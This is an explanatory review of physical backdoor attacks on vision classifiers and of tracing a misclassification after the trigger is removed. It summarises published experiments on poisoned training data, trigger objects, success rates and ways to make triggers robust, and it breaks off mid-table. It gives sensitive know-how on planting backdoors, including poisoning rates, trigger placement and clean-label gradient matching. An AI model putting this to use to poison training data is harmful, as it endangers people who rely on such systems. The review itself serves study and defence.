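# Physical backdoor attacks on vision classifiers and their attribution after the trigger is removed

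## What a physical backdoor is and what attribution asks

A physical backdoor is a behaviour that someone hides in an image-recognition system during its training and that a real object later activates when placed in view of the camera. For example, suppose a small yellow sticker on a stop sign makes a car's software read it as a speed-limit sign, and the car drives on through the junction. Someone then removes the sticker. When engineers drive the same car past the same sign, the software recognises the stop sign every time, so they have one past error that they cannot reproduce.

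Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that brought backdoors in image classifiers to wide attention, used the misread stop sign as their example of the danger. The removal of the sticker adds a second problem, attribution: establishing what caused the error, how that cause got into the system, and who put it there. (Machine-learning researchers also use the word for methods that highlight the pixels behind an answer, which is a much narrower matter.)

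### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "stop", "speed limit" or "warning". It receives the picture as a grid of numbers, with one or more for each pixel. It multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, to compute a probability for each label. It then returns the label with the highest probability.

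A vision classifier learns to recognise a stop sign from example images that already carry the right label, not from written rules. This method, called supervised learning, sets the model's weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as adjusting a model to minimise a loss function, a number that is large when the model is wrong. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the image's label. If the label is "stop" and the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3. The training program works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves every weight a little in that direction, and repeats this many times.

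Developers then test the trained model on a validation set, labelled images that they kept out of training. If the model does well on these images, they infer that it has learned something general about road signs.

### The training objective with poison in it

Suppose an attacker wants the yellow sticker to produce the answer "speed limit". The attacker slips extra pictures into the training data, showing stop signs with the sticker on them and carrying the label "speed limit". These are poisoned images. The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write what training then does as a sum of two losses:

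$$\min_{\theta}\;\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,x_i,y_i)}_{\text{loss on clean images}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(\theta,x'_j,y_t)}_{\text{loss on poisoned images}}$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, and "min" with θ beneath it means that training adjusts them to make the total as small as possible. Each of the *n* clean images *x*ᵢ has a correct label *y*ᵢ. The *m* poisoned images *x*′ⱼ all have the same target label, *y*ₜ. The loss for a single image, ℓ, is cross-entropy.

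A model that ignores the sticker will label the poisoned stop signs "stop" and have a large loss in the second sum, while a model that labels every stop sign "speed limit" will have a large loss in the first. Only the sticker reliably separates the two groups, so the weights that lower both sums respond to it. The resulting backdoored model works normally on ordinary images and outputs the attacker's label when the trigger is present.

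Gu and colleagues explain how one network can both read signs and respond to a trigger by comparing it to two networks side by side. One reads signs, the other only looks for the trigger, and a final layer overrides the first whenever the second detects it. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user has fixed the design. But a large network has spare capacity, and training on poisoned data produces weights that perform both tasks within that design.

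The person training the classifier need not know about the attack. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that when the attacker does not control training, the victim minimises the same loss function as for an honest classifier. The training program treats all *n* + *m* images alike, and only the attacker knows that the loss is summed over two sets of images, one clean and one poisoned.

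### Three numbers, and what a validation set misses

The poisoning rate is the share of all training images that are poisoned, *m*/(*n* + *m*). With *n* = 750 clean images and *m* = 250 poisoned ones, the rate is 250/1000, or 25%. Not all papers use this denominator, so rates from different papers may not be directly comparable. Gu and colleagues, for example, pick a fraction *p* of the original training images and add poisoned copies of them, so adding 250 copies to 750 originals makes *p* one third.

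The rate determines how much weight training gives the backdoor. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), writes the objective with averages instead of sums, as the average error on clean images plus a weight λ₁ times the average error on poisoned ones. The ordinary stamped-patch attack corresponds to λ₁ = *m*/*n*, which is one third in the example. Someone who controls only the data can therefore strengthen or weaken the backdoor by choosing how many poisoned images to add. The survey's full formula also penalizes poisoned images that a person or a program could spot, since adding too many, or making them too odd, risks discovery.

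The other two numbers describe the finished model. In the notation of Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, clean accuracy is the probability that the model's answer *f*(*x*) equals the correct label *y* on test images without the trigger:

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\Pr\,[\,f(x)=y\,]$$

Attack success rate is the probability that the model gives the target label once the trigger is in the image, where *T*(*x*) means the image *x* with the trigger added:

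$$\text{attack success rate}=\Pr\,[\,f(T(x))=y_t\,]$$

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) calculates the attack success rate using only images whose true label is not already the target. Without this restriction, even a model with no backdoor scores above zero, because some test images belong to the target class. Wenger and colleagues recorded a rate of about 10% for models with no backdoor in a ten-class test, which is what one class in ten would contribute.

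The formula for clean accuracy doesn't include *T*, so two models that agree on every image without the trigger have the same clean accuracy, even if they behave differently when the sticker appears. If a validation set holds 10,000 pictures of signs and none has the sticker on it, the backdoor causes none of the errors, and adding more pictures without the sticker wouldn't change that. Gu and colleagues model a customer who accepts a model only if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches a required level. A strict threshold catches an attacker who has damaged the model's ordinary performance, but it doesn't constrain how the model behaves with the sticker, because the set contains no images with it.

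The engineers at the junction are in the same position. Once the sticker is gone, every photograph they take of the sign is another validation image without the trigger. The backdoor is still in the weights, but the engineers no longer have the only input that would reveal it. They could test the car with stickers on the sign, but they would need to know roughly which sticker to use, how large it should be and where to put it.

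### Three routes of entry

A backdoor can enter through training data from elsewhere, a company that does the training, or a model that someone else has already trained. Li and colleagues compare these cases by what each side controls. The attacker's control increases from the top of this table to the bottom.

| Route | What the attacker must control | What the user still controls |
|---|---|---|
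| Poisoned data | Some of the training images, and sometimes their labels | The whole dataset, the training, the finished model and its use |
| Outsourced training | The data and settings in the actual training run | The network's design, the finished model after delivery and its use |
| Tampered pretrained model | Everything up to the model's release | The model's use, and later retraining if the user holds the files |

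Poisoning the training data requires the least from the attacker. Wenger and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a small number of mislabelled pictures but doesn't know the model's internal design or control how it is trained. This is dirty-label poisoning, which a person could catch by checking the labels against the pictures. That check finds nothing in clean-label poisoning, where every label is correct. For a physical trigger, the attacker also needs training pictures that show the trigger object, made either by photographing it or by pasting its image in.

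A dishonest training contractor has far more freedom. Gu and colleagues assume the contractor may add images, change settings such as the size of each training step, or write the weights by hand. But the returned model must fit the design the customer specified and pass a validation set the contractor has not seen.

Developers use pretrained models because training from scratch is expensive. In transfer learning, they download a network that someone else trained, keep most of its weights and retrain the last few layers on their own images. An attacker who uses this route cannot control the model after it is downloaded, so the backdoor has to survive the retraining. If it does, one tampered file can reach many products. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks in which classifiers built on a compromised base model inherit its backdoor. Their survey also covers attacks outside the three routes,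 in which someone flips a single bit of the model in a device's memory after deployment.

The routes leave different evidence for an investigator. Poisoned data may still be on the developer's disks, but a contractor's poisoned images may never have reached the developer. Abbasi and colleagues warn that if the attacker edited the weights directly, the training data may show no clear sign of the attack.

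Vassilev and colleagues judge poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases they document are a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted within a day in 2016, campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, and doctored samples sent to a malware-scanning service. All three systems kept learning from what outsiders sent them, and none was an image classifier.

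### Evasion attacks, and triggers that exist only in the file

A sticker can also fool a classifier whose training has not been tampered with. In an evasion attack, the attacker does not change the model but designs an input, called an adversarial example, that exploits the model's existing weaknesses. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports such an attack on a real stop sign, using only black and white stickers. The target classifier gave the wrong answer the attackers had chosen in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle.

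From the roadside, an evasion attack could look just like a backdoor. Li and colleagues distinguish the two by what the attacker needs and when. An evasion attack requires no access to training, but the attacker has to compute the pattern, typically by querying the model many times and adjusting the pattern according to its outputs. To plant a backdoor, the attacker needs access to some part of training but no computation afterwards, because the model has learned to respond to a pattern the attacker picked in advance. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) makes the same distinction between a precisely perturbed input and a deliberately mistrained network.

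The choice of pattern may help an investigator judge whether a sticker came from an evasion attack. An evasion sticker must carry the shapes and colours that the optimisation produced, whereas a backdoor trigger can be almost anything the camera resolves. Gu and colleagues note that this freedom could make the trigger less noticeable. A plain office sticker that changes a classifier's answer is therefore weak evidence against an evasion attack. It is not evidence of a backdoor, because a model can also learn an odd association by chance from unpoisoned training data. Researchers call such an association a "natural backdoor", and the object that sets it off is more plainly called an "accidental trigger".

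Most research on backdoors has used digital triggers, patterns that the attacker writes into the image file. To use one, the attacker needs access to the software between the camera and the classifier while the system is running. Wenger and colleagues regard that as a strong assumption and instead study physical triggers, which are real objects that the camera photographs. To attack a car's classifier, for example, the attacker then needs access only to the roadside, but distance, angle and light change how the trigger looks. A backdoor is physical if its trigger is a real object at the time of the attack, even if the training images were edited digitally. BadNets used training pictures of signs with yellow squares pasted on, and later tried a real Post-it note.

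### The four questions of attribution

An investigator who holds one misread stop sign and no sticker has four things to find out:

1. Did an object in the scene cause the error?
2. Was the model's response to that object planted or accidental?
3. Through which data or model did the response enter?
4. Who was responsible?

Classifiers misread signs even when nobody has tampered with them, so it is hard even to establish whether an object caused an error. The baseline sign detector in BadNets, which was trained without a backdoor, correctly identified only 89.7% of ordinary stop signs, so a single error from such a system is weak evidence of tampering. To implicate an object, an investigator has to know that it was present, which depends on what the vehicle's recorders kept, and then show that the classifier's output changes when the object is added or removed and everything else stays the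 same.

Even if that experiment works, it gives no evidence of intent, because a planted trigger and an accidental one can produce the same wrong answer with the same regularity. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without some further assumption about the attack. Answering the second question therefore requires evidence or assumptions beyond the model's behaviour at the junction.

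Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, also known as poison traceback, which traces a recorded misclassification back to the training images that caused it. The technique requires that someone kept the training set and will share it. It identifies only the images, which may have passed through several parties before reaching the developer.

Responsibility is even harder to assign, because a backdoor attack takes two acts, which different people can perform. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature to require control of both the training data and the input at the time of use. One person may have poisoned a public dataset years earlier, and another, who bought or heard of the secret, may have put up the sticker. The second person may also be innocent, since anyone might stick a common yellow note on a sign without knowing it is a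 trigger. Li and colleagues describe backdoors triggered by ordinary features of the scene, such as a car that is green or has racing stripes, so a driver can activate one just by passing. In principle, someone could also find an accidental trigger and use it on purpose, which would be an attack on the car even though nobody had tampered with its model.

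## The first experiments with stickers, glasses and other objects

In 2017 two groups planted backdoors in image classifiers and then tried to activate them with ordinary objects. One group used a yellow Post-it note and the other used two pairs of glasses. Neither reported more than fifty photographs of a real trigger. Wenger and colleagues reported the first large set of such photographs in 2020, and most of the early evidence on physical triggers is based on it.

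### A Post-it note on a stop sign

Gu and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN, a network that finds and labels objects in photographs. One part of the network extracts features from the picture, another proposes rectangles that might contain an object, and a final part labels or rejects each rectangle. Gu and colleagues trained it on 8,612 photographs of American road signs in three classes: stop, speed-limit and warning signs. *CIS-BA* (2025), a later paper on attacking object detectors, credits them with the first backdoor in one.

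BadNets tested three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. For training, the researchers pasted the trigger onto existing photographs of stop signs and scaled it to the sign, but they could not tilt it to match because they had no data on each sign's angle. They then relabelled the edited stop signs as speed-limit signs and trained a separate model for each trigger.

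| Result (%) | No backdoor | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average clean accuracy | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues consider the averages close enough to the baseline for the models to pass a validation test. But on speed-limit signs, the bomb model was twelve points worse than the clean model, so a customer who checked each class separately might well have rejected it.

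The researchers stuck a standard yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. It would probably have read the sign correctly without the note, as it did 87.8% of ordinary stop signs in testing. The photograph is the only physical result in the paper. It shows that a model trained on squares pasted into images can respond to a real one, but a single picture can't establish a success rate or show whether the attack works at other distances, at other angles or in different light.

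A sticker can also cause errors in a model without a backdoor. In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a model to give a random wrong label to any picture containing the yellow square, and they tested the baseline model, which had no backdoor, on the same edited pictures. The baseline's average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, and its accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 72.6%, perhaps because the square hid part of the sign. The backdoored model got only 1.3% of the pictures right. An investigator who puts a sticker back on a sign therefore has to show that the error recurs far more often than in a comparable model without a backdoor.

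Gu and colleagues also measured how strongly each neuron, or small computing unit, responded in the last feature-extracting layer of the random-label model. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was in the picture, and the trigger did not affect the others. In an earlier test on handwritten digits, the first layer contained filters devoted to the trigger. They found none in the first layer of the sign models, and suggest that the network needs several layers to detect the trigger because signs appear at many sizes and angles.

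### Retraining on Swedish signs

The trigger neurons matter for transfer learning because a user who downloads a model usually keeps its feature-extracting layers. Gu and colleagues simulated this by taking a backdoored model for American traffic signs, keeping those layers, and retraining the remaining three layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs in five classes.

The new model read 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% of a model built from a clean American one. With the trigger on the signs, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the clean model's fell only to 70.2%. The trigger neurons still fired. The backdoor had therefore survived retraining, but it was much weaker, and most signs with the trigger still got the right label. Amplifying the trigger neurons before releasing the American model strengthened the effect but also lowered accuracy on ordinary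 signs. At one setting, accuracy fell to 45.1% with the trigger and to 68.3% without it.

Gu and colleagues then checked how easily a tampered file could reach users. The Caffe Model Zoo, at the time the most popular public collection of pretrained models, held 39 models. Each entry could include a hash, a code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. For one model, the published hash did not match the download, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. Another 22 entries had no hash at all. Gu and colleagues suspect that the mismatched model's creator had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. But an investigator would later have had little evidence of which version a company had downloaded.

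### Glasses as a key

Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs the whole training process. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes an attacker who knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add a few images. Its example is a building that admits staff by face recognition. Someone on the data-collection team adds some pictures, and then a person wearing a particular pair of glasses can pass for an employee with access to most rooms.

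The experiment used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. The digital version of the attack pasted a picture of glasses onto faces and labeled those images with the target's name. With 57 poisoned images, about one in ten thousand, the attack success rate reached around 90% on edited test pictures. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained without poisoned images.

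For the physical test, Chen and colleagues bought no special equipment and photographed five friends from five angles, in black sunglasses and in red-framed reading glasses, which made 50 photographs. To test one person, they trained the model on the 20 photographs of the other four in the same glasses, so it had never seen the tested face. They also added a varying number of edited images to the training data, with the glasses blended in so faintly that someone checking the dataset would hardly notice them.

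The results varied considerably from person to person. With the sunglasses, two people reached a 100% success rate after 40 poisoned images, 20 of them real photographs, but the other three stayed below 100% even after 200. The reading glasses worked less well, though they reached at least 20% for everyone after 80 poisoned images. Each percentage is based on five photographs, so a single photograph changes it by 20 points, and a rate of 20% means that one photograph worked. That may be enough at a locked door, where the wearer can turn their head and try again.

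### Seven objects on ten faces

Wenger and colleagues tested physical triggers on a larger scale. They photographed ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. Of the 3,205 photographs, 535 showed no object. They used the photographs to test the attack and four published defences, and the defences mostly failed.

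The experiments used three common networks, VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet, which had been pretrained on large face datasets. The last two layers were retrained to recognise the volunteers. Each volunteer served in turn as the target. The table gives the average attack success rate when a quarter of the training images were poisoned, with clean accuracy in brackets. Without a backdoor, clean accuracy was 99% to 100%.

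| Object | VGG16 (%) | ResNet50 (%) | DenseNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100 (98) | 98 (90) | 96 (90) |
| Sunglasses | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 94 (99) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99 (99) | 99 (90) | 95 (92) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99 (99) | 99 (90) | 95 (93) |
| White tape | 98 (98) | 95 (97) | 81 (94) |
| Bandana | 98 (100) | 99 (100) | 98 (94) |
| Earrings | 69 (92) | 58 (89) | 85 (63) |

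Wenger and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs to poison 15% to 25% of the training images. They call the effect on clean accuracy negligible, which is fair for VGG16. But with the dots and tattoos, the other two networks lost seven to ten percentage points, a drop that a careful buyer could notice.

The earrings failed as a trigger, with an attack success rate of only 80% on VGG16 even when 40% of the images were poisoned, and clean accuracy fell to 75%. Their size could not explain this, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well. Wenger and colleagues suspected the position. They made class activation maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contribute most to the model's answer, and found that the model relied on the face whether or not the person wore earrings. They then moved the earring around the picture digitally and trained new models for each position.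 The attack succeeded on VGG16 99% of the time when the earring was in the middle of the face, and less often as it moved outwards. When they put the sunglasses and the bandana around the neck instead, success on VGG16 fell to 81% for the sunglasses and 72% for the bandana.

DenseNet fit this pattern less well. Sunglasses at the neck still had a success rate of 100% and the bandana 95%, but clean accuracy dropped to 82% and 64%. Wenger and colleagues think that when a network cannot use the object, it connects the target label with facial features in the poisoned photographs instead, and then misidentifies people who are wearing nothing unusual. Many of the errors on clean pictures did go to the target label. A model that assigns the target label too often will also score some successes that have nothing to do with the object, so the high rates on DenseNet may overstate how well the attack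 works. A badly placed trigger seems to reduce the attack's success rate, clean accuracy, or both. On a road sign, the equivalent of the face is presumably the sign itself and not its pole, but the position experiments used only faces.

### Weaker attackers, and a test beyond faces

To imitate an attacker with access to only part of a dataset, Wenger and colleagues mixed photographs of their ten volunteers with photographs of 65 public figures. The attacker could contribute only the volunteers' pictures, a quarter of which were poisoned, and the target was one of the public figures. The attack still worked 100% of the time with sunglasses, 99% with the filled-in tattoo, 98% with the bandana and 97% with the outline tattoo. Its success rate fell to 85% with the dots and 68% with the white tape. In a few tests with up to 500 people, the success rates for the sunglasses and bandana stayed above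 95%.

They also pasted sunglasses and bandanas onto clean pictures, trained models on those, and tested the models on people wearing the real things. The attack succeeded about as often with real objects as with pasted ones. If this holds generally, an attacker doesn't need to photograph anyone wearing the trigger.

Other results are less encouraging for the attacker. Chen and colleagues found that their faintly blended glasses needed real photographs alongside the edited ones. *BadDet+* (2026), a paper on object detectors, cites 2024 work by Doan and colleagues in which models trained on synthetic triggers did not fully generalize to physical ones. The gap probably depends on how closely the pasted object resembles the real one as the camera sees it, and a close match is easy to get with sunglasses on a well-lit portrait.

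Wenger and colleagues ran one small test on objects other than faces. The model had to recognise nine kinds of object, such as backpacks, mugs and running shoes, and the trigger was a yellow smiley sticker. Clean accuracy and attack success both settled at around 90% once more than 5% to 10% of the training images were poisoned. However, according to their supplement, the 120 clean pictures of each object came from ImageNet, a public image collection, while they took the 40 poisoned ones in their own surroundings. The model could therefore have identified the poisoned pictures by the background or the camera instead of the sticker. Photographing the same objects in the same rooms without the sticker would have tested this.

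### Why a consistent object becomes a shortcut

The possible flaw in that test comes from the same process that makes backdoors work. Training strengthens any feature that helps to predict the label, even one unrelated to the label's meaning. Researchers call such an unrelated feature a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, treats a trigger as a shortcut that someone adds deliberately. The link between the sticker and "speed limit" exists only in the tampered dataset.

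The arithmetic of training shows why the link forms so easily. Take a neuron that responds only to the sticker, like the ones Gu and colleagues found. Its output *a* is positive when the sticker is in the picture and zero otherwise. A weight *w* connects it to the score for the target label. Let *p* be the probability that the model currently gives the target label, and η the size of a training step. With cross-entropy loss and the usual final layer, one step on one image changes *w* by

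$$\Delta w=\begin{cases}+\,\eta\,(1-p)\,a & \text{if the image has the target label}\\[3pt]-\,\eta\,p\,a & \text{if the image has any other label}\end{cases}$$

For a picture without the sticker, *a* is zero, so *w* does not change, however many such pictures there are. Poisoned images all have the sticker and the target label, so they raise *w* until *p* is close to 1, and nothing in the dataset lowers *w*. A neuron that responds to the sign's octagonal shape gets conflicting corrections, because ordinary stop signs tie it to "stop" and poisoned ones to "speed limit".

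This assumes that the network has a neuron for the sticker, or can develop one. If someone retrains only the last layers, the earlier layers must already respond to the object. That may be part of the reason earrings did so badly in networks that had learned their features from faces.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) measured how fast models learn the shortcut. The team poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with each of nine attacks in turn, and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. In all nine cases the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks it was almost zero after two passes through the data. The triggers were digital, so a real object seen from changing angles may take longer to learn.

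The second line of the formula matters when clean pictures contain something similar to the trigger. Wenger and colleagues photographed people in 26 other accessories and showed the pictures to the backdoored models. More than half of the accessories activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, with hats and headbands among the worst. Only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated the sunglasses backdoor. This was because three of the volunteers wore ordinary eyeglasses in their clean photographs, and the correct labels on those photographs weakened any link between glasses in general and the target. When Wenger and colleagues removed the three volunteers and trained again, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time.

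A model may therefore learn a much broader trigger than the attacker intended, such as "something over the eyes", unless the training data requires a more precise one. In Chen and colleagues' far larger dataset, the wrong glasses never activated the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) offers a geometric explanation of how one backdoor can have several triggers. Adding the trigger shifts the network's internal description of a picture into a region where every picture gets the target label, and any other change that causes a similar shift can have the same effect. An investigator who finds an object that reproduces the error therefore can't assume it is the one the attacker chose.

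Some objects also make better shortcuts than others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that networks tend to rely on features that are easy to extract, even when other features predict the label better, and that properties such as size and colour affect which features they use. This fits Chen and colleagues' results with blended glasses, where thin black frames needed about ten times as many poisoned images as purple sunglasses. Chen and colleagues attributed the difference to the larger area that the sunglasses cover.

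### From ten faces to a production model

Wenger and colleagues' main experiment needed only about 143 poisoned photographs to reach a poisoning rate of 25%, because they were added to just 428 clean ones (80% of the 535 clean photographs). To reach the same rate in a dataset with a million clean images, an attacker would have to add more than 330,000 poisoned ones. An outsider probably couldn't do that unnoticed.

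It isn't clear, though, that the poisoning rate is what matters. Chen and colleagues needed only 57 edited images among 600,000. Li, Koren and colleagues found that four of six digital attacks came close to 100% success with 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. If physical triggers behave the same way, a few hundred good photographs might be enough even for a large dataset. None of these experiments measured how many more real photographs a larger dataset requires. The test with 75 people comes closest, and in it the weaker triggers became less effective while the sunglasses did not.

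Transfer learning also makes the results harder to extend. Wenger and colleagues retrained only a few layers of networks that others had trained on clean data, whereas a large developer may train every layer on its own images. Chen and colleagues tried both approaches, and which one needed fewer poisoned images varied with the trigger. With pasted purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images gave over 90% success on a network trained from scratch, but a pretrained one needed 230 to reach 93%. For one person in the real reading glasses, 20 poisoned images gave 100% success on the pretrained network, while 200 were not enough on the one trained from scratch.

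Portraits also differ from the view from a car. Wenger and colleagues' models classified photographs of ten people who had posed for the camera, and a model without a backdoor made almost no mistakes. A vehicle's camera may capture a sign from a distance and at an angle, with the sticker only a few pixels wide. The only physical evidence these early studies offer on recognizing road signs from a vehicle is the photograph of a stop sign with a Post-it note.

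## Later experiments on viewing conditions, correct labels and switchable triggers

As a car approaches a stop sign, a sticker on the sign grows in the camera's picture, changes angle and may pass from shade into sunlight. A backdoor that responds only to the sticker exactly as it looked in training will probably miss it for most of the approach. The early attacks also relied on poisoned photographs that took time to make and had visibly wrong labels, and the trigger stayed in plain view, where anyone might notice it and take it down. Several groups worked on these problems between 2021 and 2026.

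### A trigger that moves by three pixels

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, tested how changes to a trigger's position and shade affect a backdoor attack. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. The trigger was a black-and-grey square of three by three pixels in one corner. With the square in its original position, the attack success rate was 100%. When they moved it by two or three pixels, the rate fell below 50%. Darkening the grey part also cut the rate sharply, while lightening it made little difference.

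A user can exploit this weakness without knowing what the trigger is. When Li, Zhai and colleagues mirrored each picture before classifying it, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to about 1%. Shrinking the picture by four pixels and placing it at a random position on a black background worked almost as well.

The attacker's remedy is to vary the poisoned images. In the notation of the training objective given earlier, the loss on poisoned images becomes an average over random changes *R*, such as a flip or a shift:

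$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\ell\big(\theta,R(x'_j),y_t\big)$$

The team could not train on every possible change, so they applied one random change to a poisoned image each time they trained on it. The attack then succeeded 100% of the time, even on mirrored and shrunken images. A neuron that fires only for a square in one corner does not fire for many of the poisoned images, so training presumably strengthens neurons that fire wherever the square appears.

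Li, Zhai and colleagues tested this physically by printing some of the pictures and photographing them from near and far. The model trained on varied images gave the target label every time, and the ordinary backdoored model failed. The researchers do not report how many pictures they printed, and photographing a flat print that already contains the trigger is a much easier test than photographing a real sign with an object on it.

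Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, ran a similar print test on nine attacks. The stamped patch worked on more than 99% of the digital files, but after printing and rephotographing it worked on none of the dog pictures and 7% of the food pictures. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 42 and 30 pictures, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

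How much a mismatch lowers the attack's success rate also depends on how much of the network the victim retrains. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (AAAI 2026), Dao, Doan and Wong compared two kinds of mislabelled training picture in face recognition: people wearing real sunglasses, and people with an image of the sunglasses pasted on. They then tested the attacks on people wearing real sunglasses. When the victim retrained only the final layer, the success rate was 73% with the pasted pictures and 99% with the real ones. When the victim retrained the whole network, the rate fell to 17% with the pasted pictures but stayed above 99% with the real ones.

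Wenger and colleagues found that pasted accessories worked about as well as real ones, but they retrained only the last two layers. Their result may not hold when a developer trains every layer.

### Triggers that grow with the object

Distance is a bigger problem when attacking an object detector, because the same person may fill half the picture or a few dozen pixels. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier attacks for using a trigger of one fixed size. They scaled their trigger, a picture of a human face, to fit each person in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They wanted the detector to miss anyone who wore the face. They assume an attacker who controls the training data and the training program, then offers the trained detector for download.

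With 10% of the labelled objects poisoned, the scaled trigger hid people 85.9% of the time, compared with 20.4% for BadDets, an earlier attack with a fixed trigger. The detector's score for finding people in clean pictures fell only from 75.0 to 74.1. With 1% poisoned, the scaled trigger still hid people 57.5% of the time. Varying one property of the poisoned pictures, such as brightness or rotation, gave a success rate of only 17% to 24%, so the kind of random variation that made the small square work in CIFAR-10 is not always enough.

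For each poisoned image, Qian and colleagues then computed the disturbance that would best stop the trigger from activating the backdoor, and continued training on the disturbed image with the attacker's label. They tested both detectors on digitally altered pictures.

| Disturbance added to test pictures | Success, scaled trigger only (%) | Success, with disturbance training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, second-strongest level | 58.7 | 82.1 |
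| Motion blur, moderate | 76.3 | 81.5 |
| Motion blur, strong | 21.2 | 34.1 |
| Rain, heaviest level | 69.4 | 76.3 |
| Colour saturation at 80% | 55.4 | 67.8 |
| Colour saturation at 20% | 25.4 | 45.1 |
| Colour saturation at 120% | 16.0 | 38.0 |

The extra training helped in every case, but the attack still failed more than half the time under strong blur or large colour changes. Qian and colleagues use saturation to imitate changes in lighting, which is a rough substitute because it alters the strength of the colours without adding shadows or glare.

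### Generated objects in the training pictures

Wang and colleagues automated the work of creating hundreds of pictures with a physical trigger, which otherwise requires an attacker to choose an object, find suitable scenes and take the photographs. A large language model suggests everyday objects that would look natural in the dataset, an image-editing model adds the chosen object to each picture, and another model checks the result. The attacker gives the edited pictures the target label. The attack requires access to the training data but no knowledge of the victim's network.

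The triggers were a red flower and a harness in pictures of dogs, and nuts and a strawberry in pictures of food. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded on 90% to 97% of edited test pictures. At the same poisoning rate, it succeeded on only 59% to 68% of 100 photographs of real scenes with each object. The generated objects evidently look enough like real ones for the backdoor to work in real scenes, but its success rate there is about 30 percentage points lower.

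Poisoning more images narrowed the gap. With 30% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded on 81% to 100% of real photographs, but an attacker can rarely supply that much of someone's dataset. Two of the eight results at that rate were 100%, up from 72% and 75% at a rate of 20%, while none of the other six rose by more than 11 points. Because those two increases are so much larger than the rest, someone should repeat the experiments before anyone relies on them.

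The labels are still wrong, so a person who checks them would find a Labrador with a flower labelled "Maltese dog". Using an ordinary object as the trigger also makes it easier to discover the backdoor by accident. Any owner who photographs a dog beside red flowers could set it off, and enough complaints about such photos might lead the developer to it.

### Correct labels and no visible trigger

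In the attack by Dao and colleagues, the attacker makes faint changes to a few ordinary pictures of the target class and keeps their correct labels. The trigger object appears nowhere in the training data. For example, a model whose training set includes slightly altered pictures of koalas, labelled "koala", mistakes a cat with a tennis ball for a koala.

This works because training responds to the direction in which each image pushes the weights, and different images can push them the same way. A photograph of a cat with a tennis ball, mislabelled "koala", would push the weights towards the backdoor. The most successful version of the attack searches for faint changes to real koala pictures that produce nearly the same push. It does so by minimising

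$$A=1-\frac{g_{\text{poison}}\cdot g_{\text{trigger}}}{\lVert g_{\text{poison}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{trigger}}\rVert}$$

where *g* with the subscript "poison" is the gradient, or direction of change in the weights, from the altered koalas, and *g* with the subscript "trigger" is the gradient from the mislabelled cats. *A* is 0 when the two directions coincide and 1 when they are at right angles.

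The experiments used 26 to 30 poisoned images, which made up 10% of the target class but 0.23% to 0.29% of the whole training set. The table compares this method with the same attack using openly mislabelled photographs. In both cases, the victim retrains the whole network.

| Trigger | Task | Mislabelled photographs (%) | Correct labels, faint changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | Faces | 99.5 | 99.1 |
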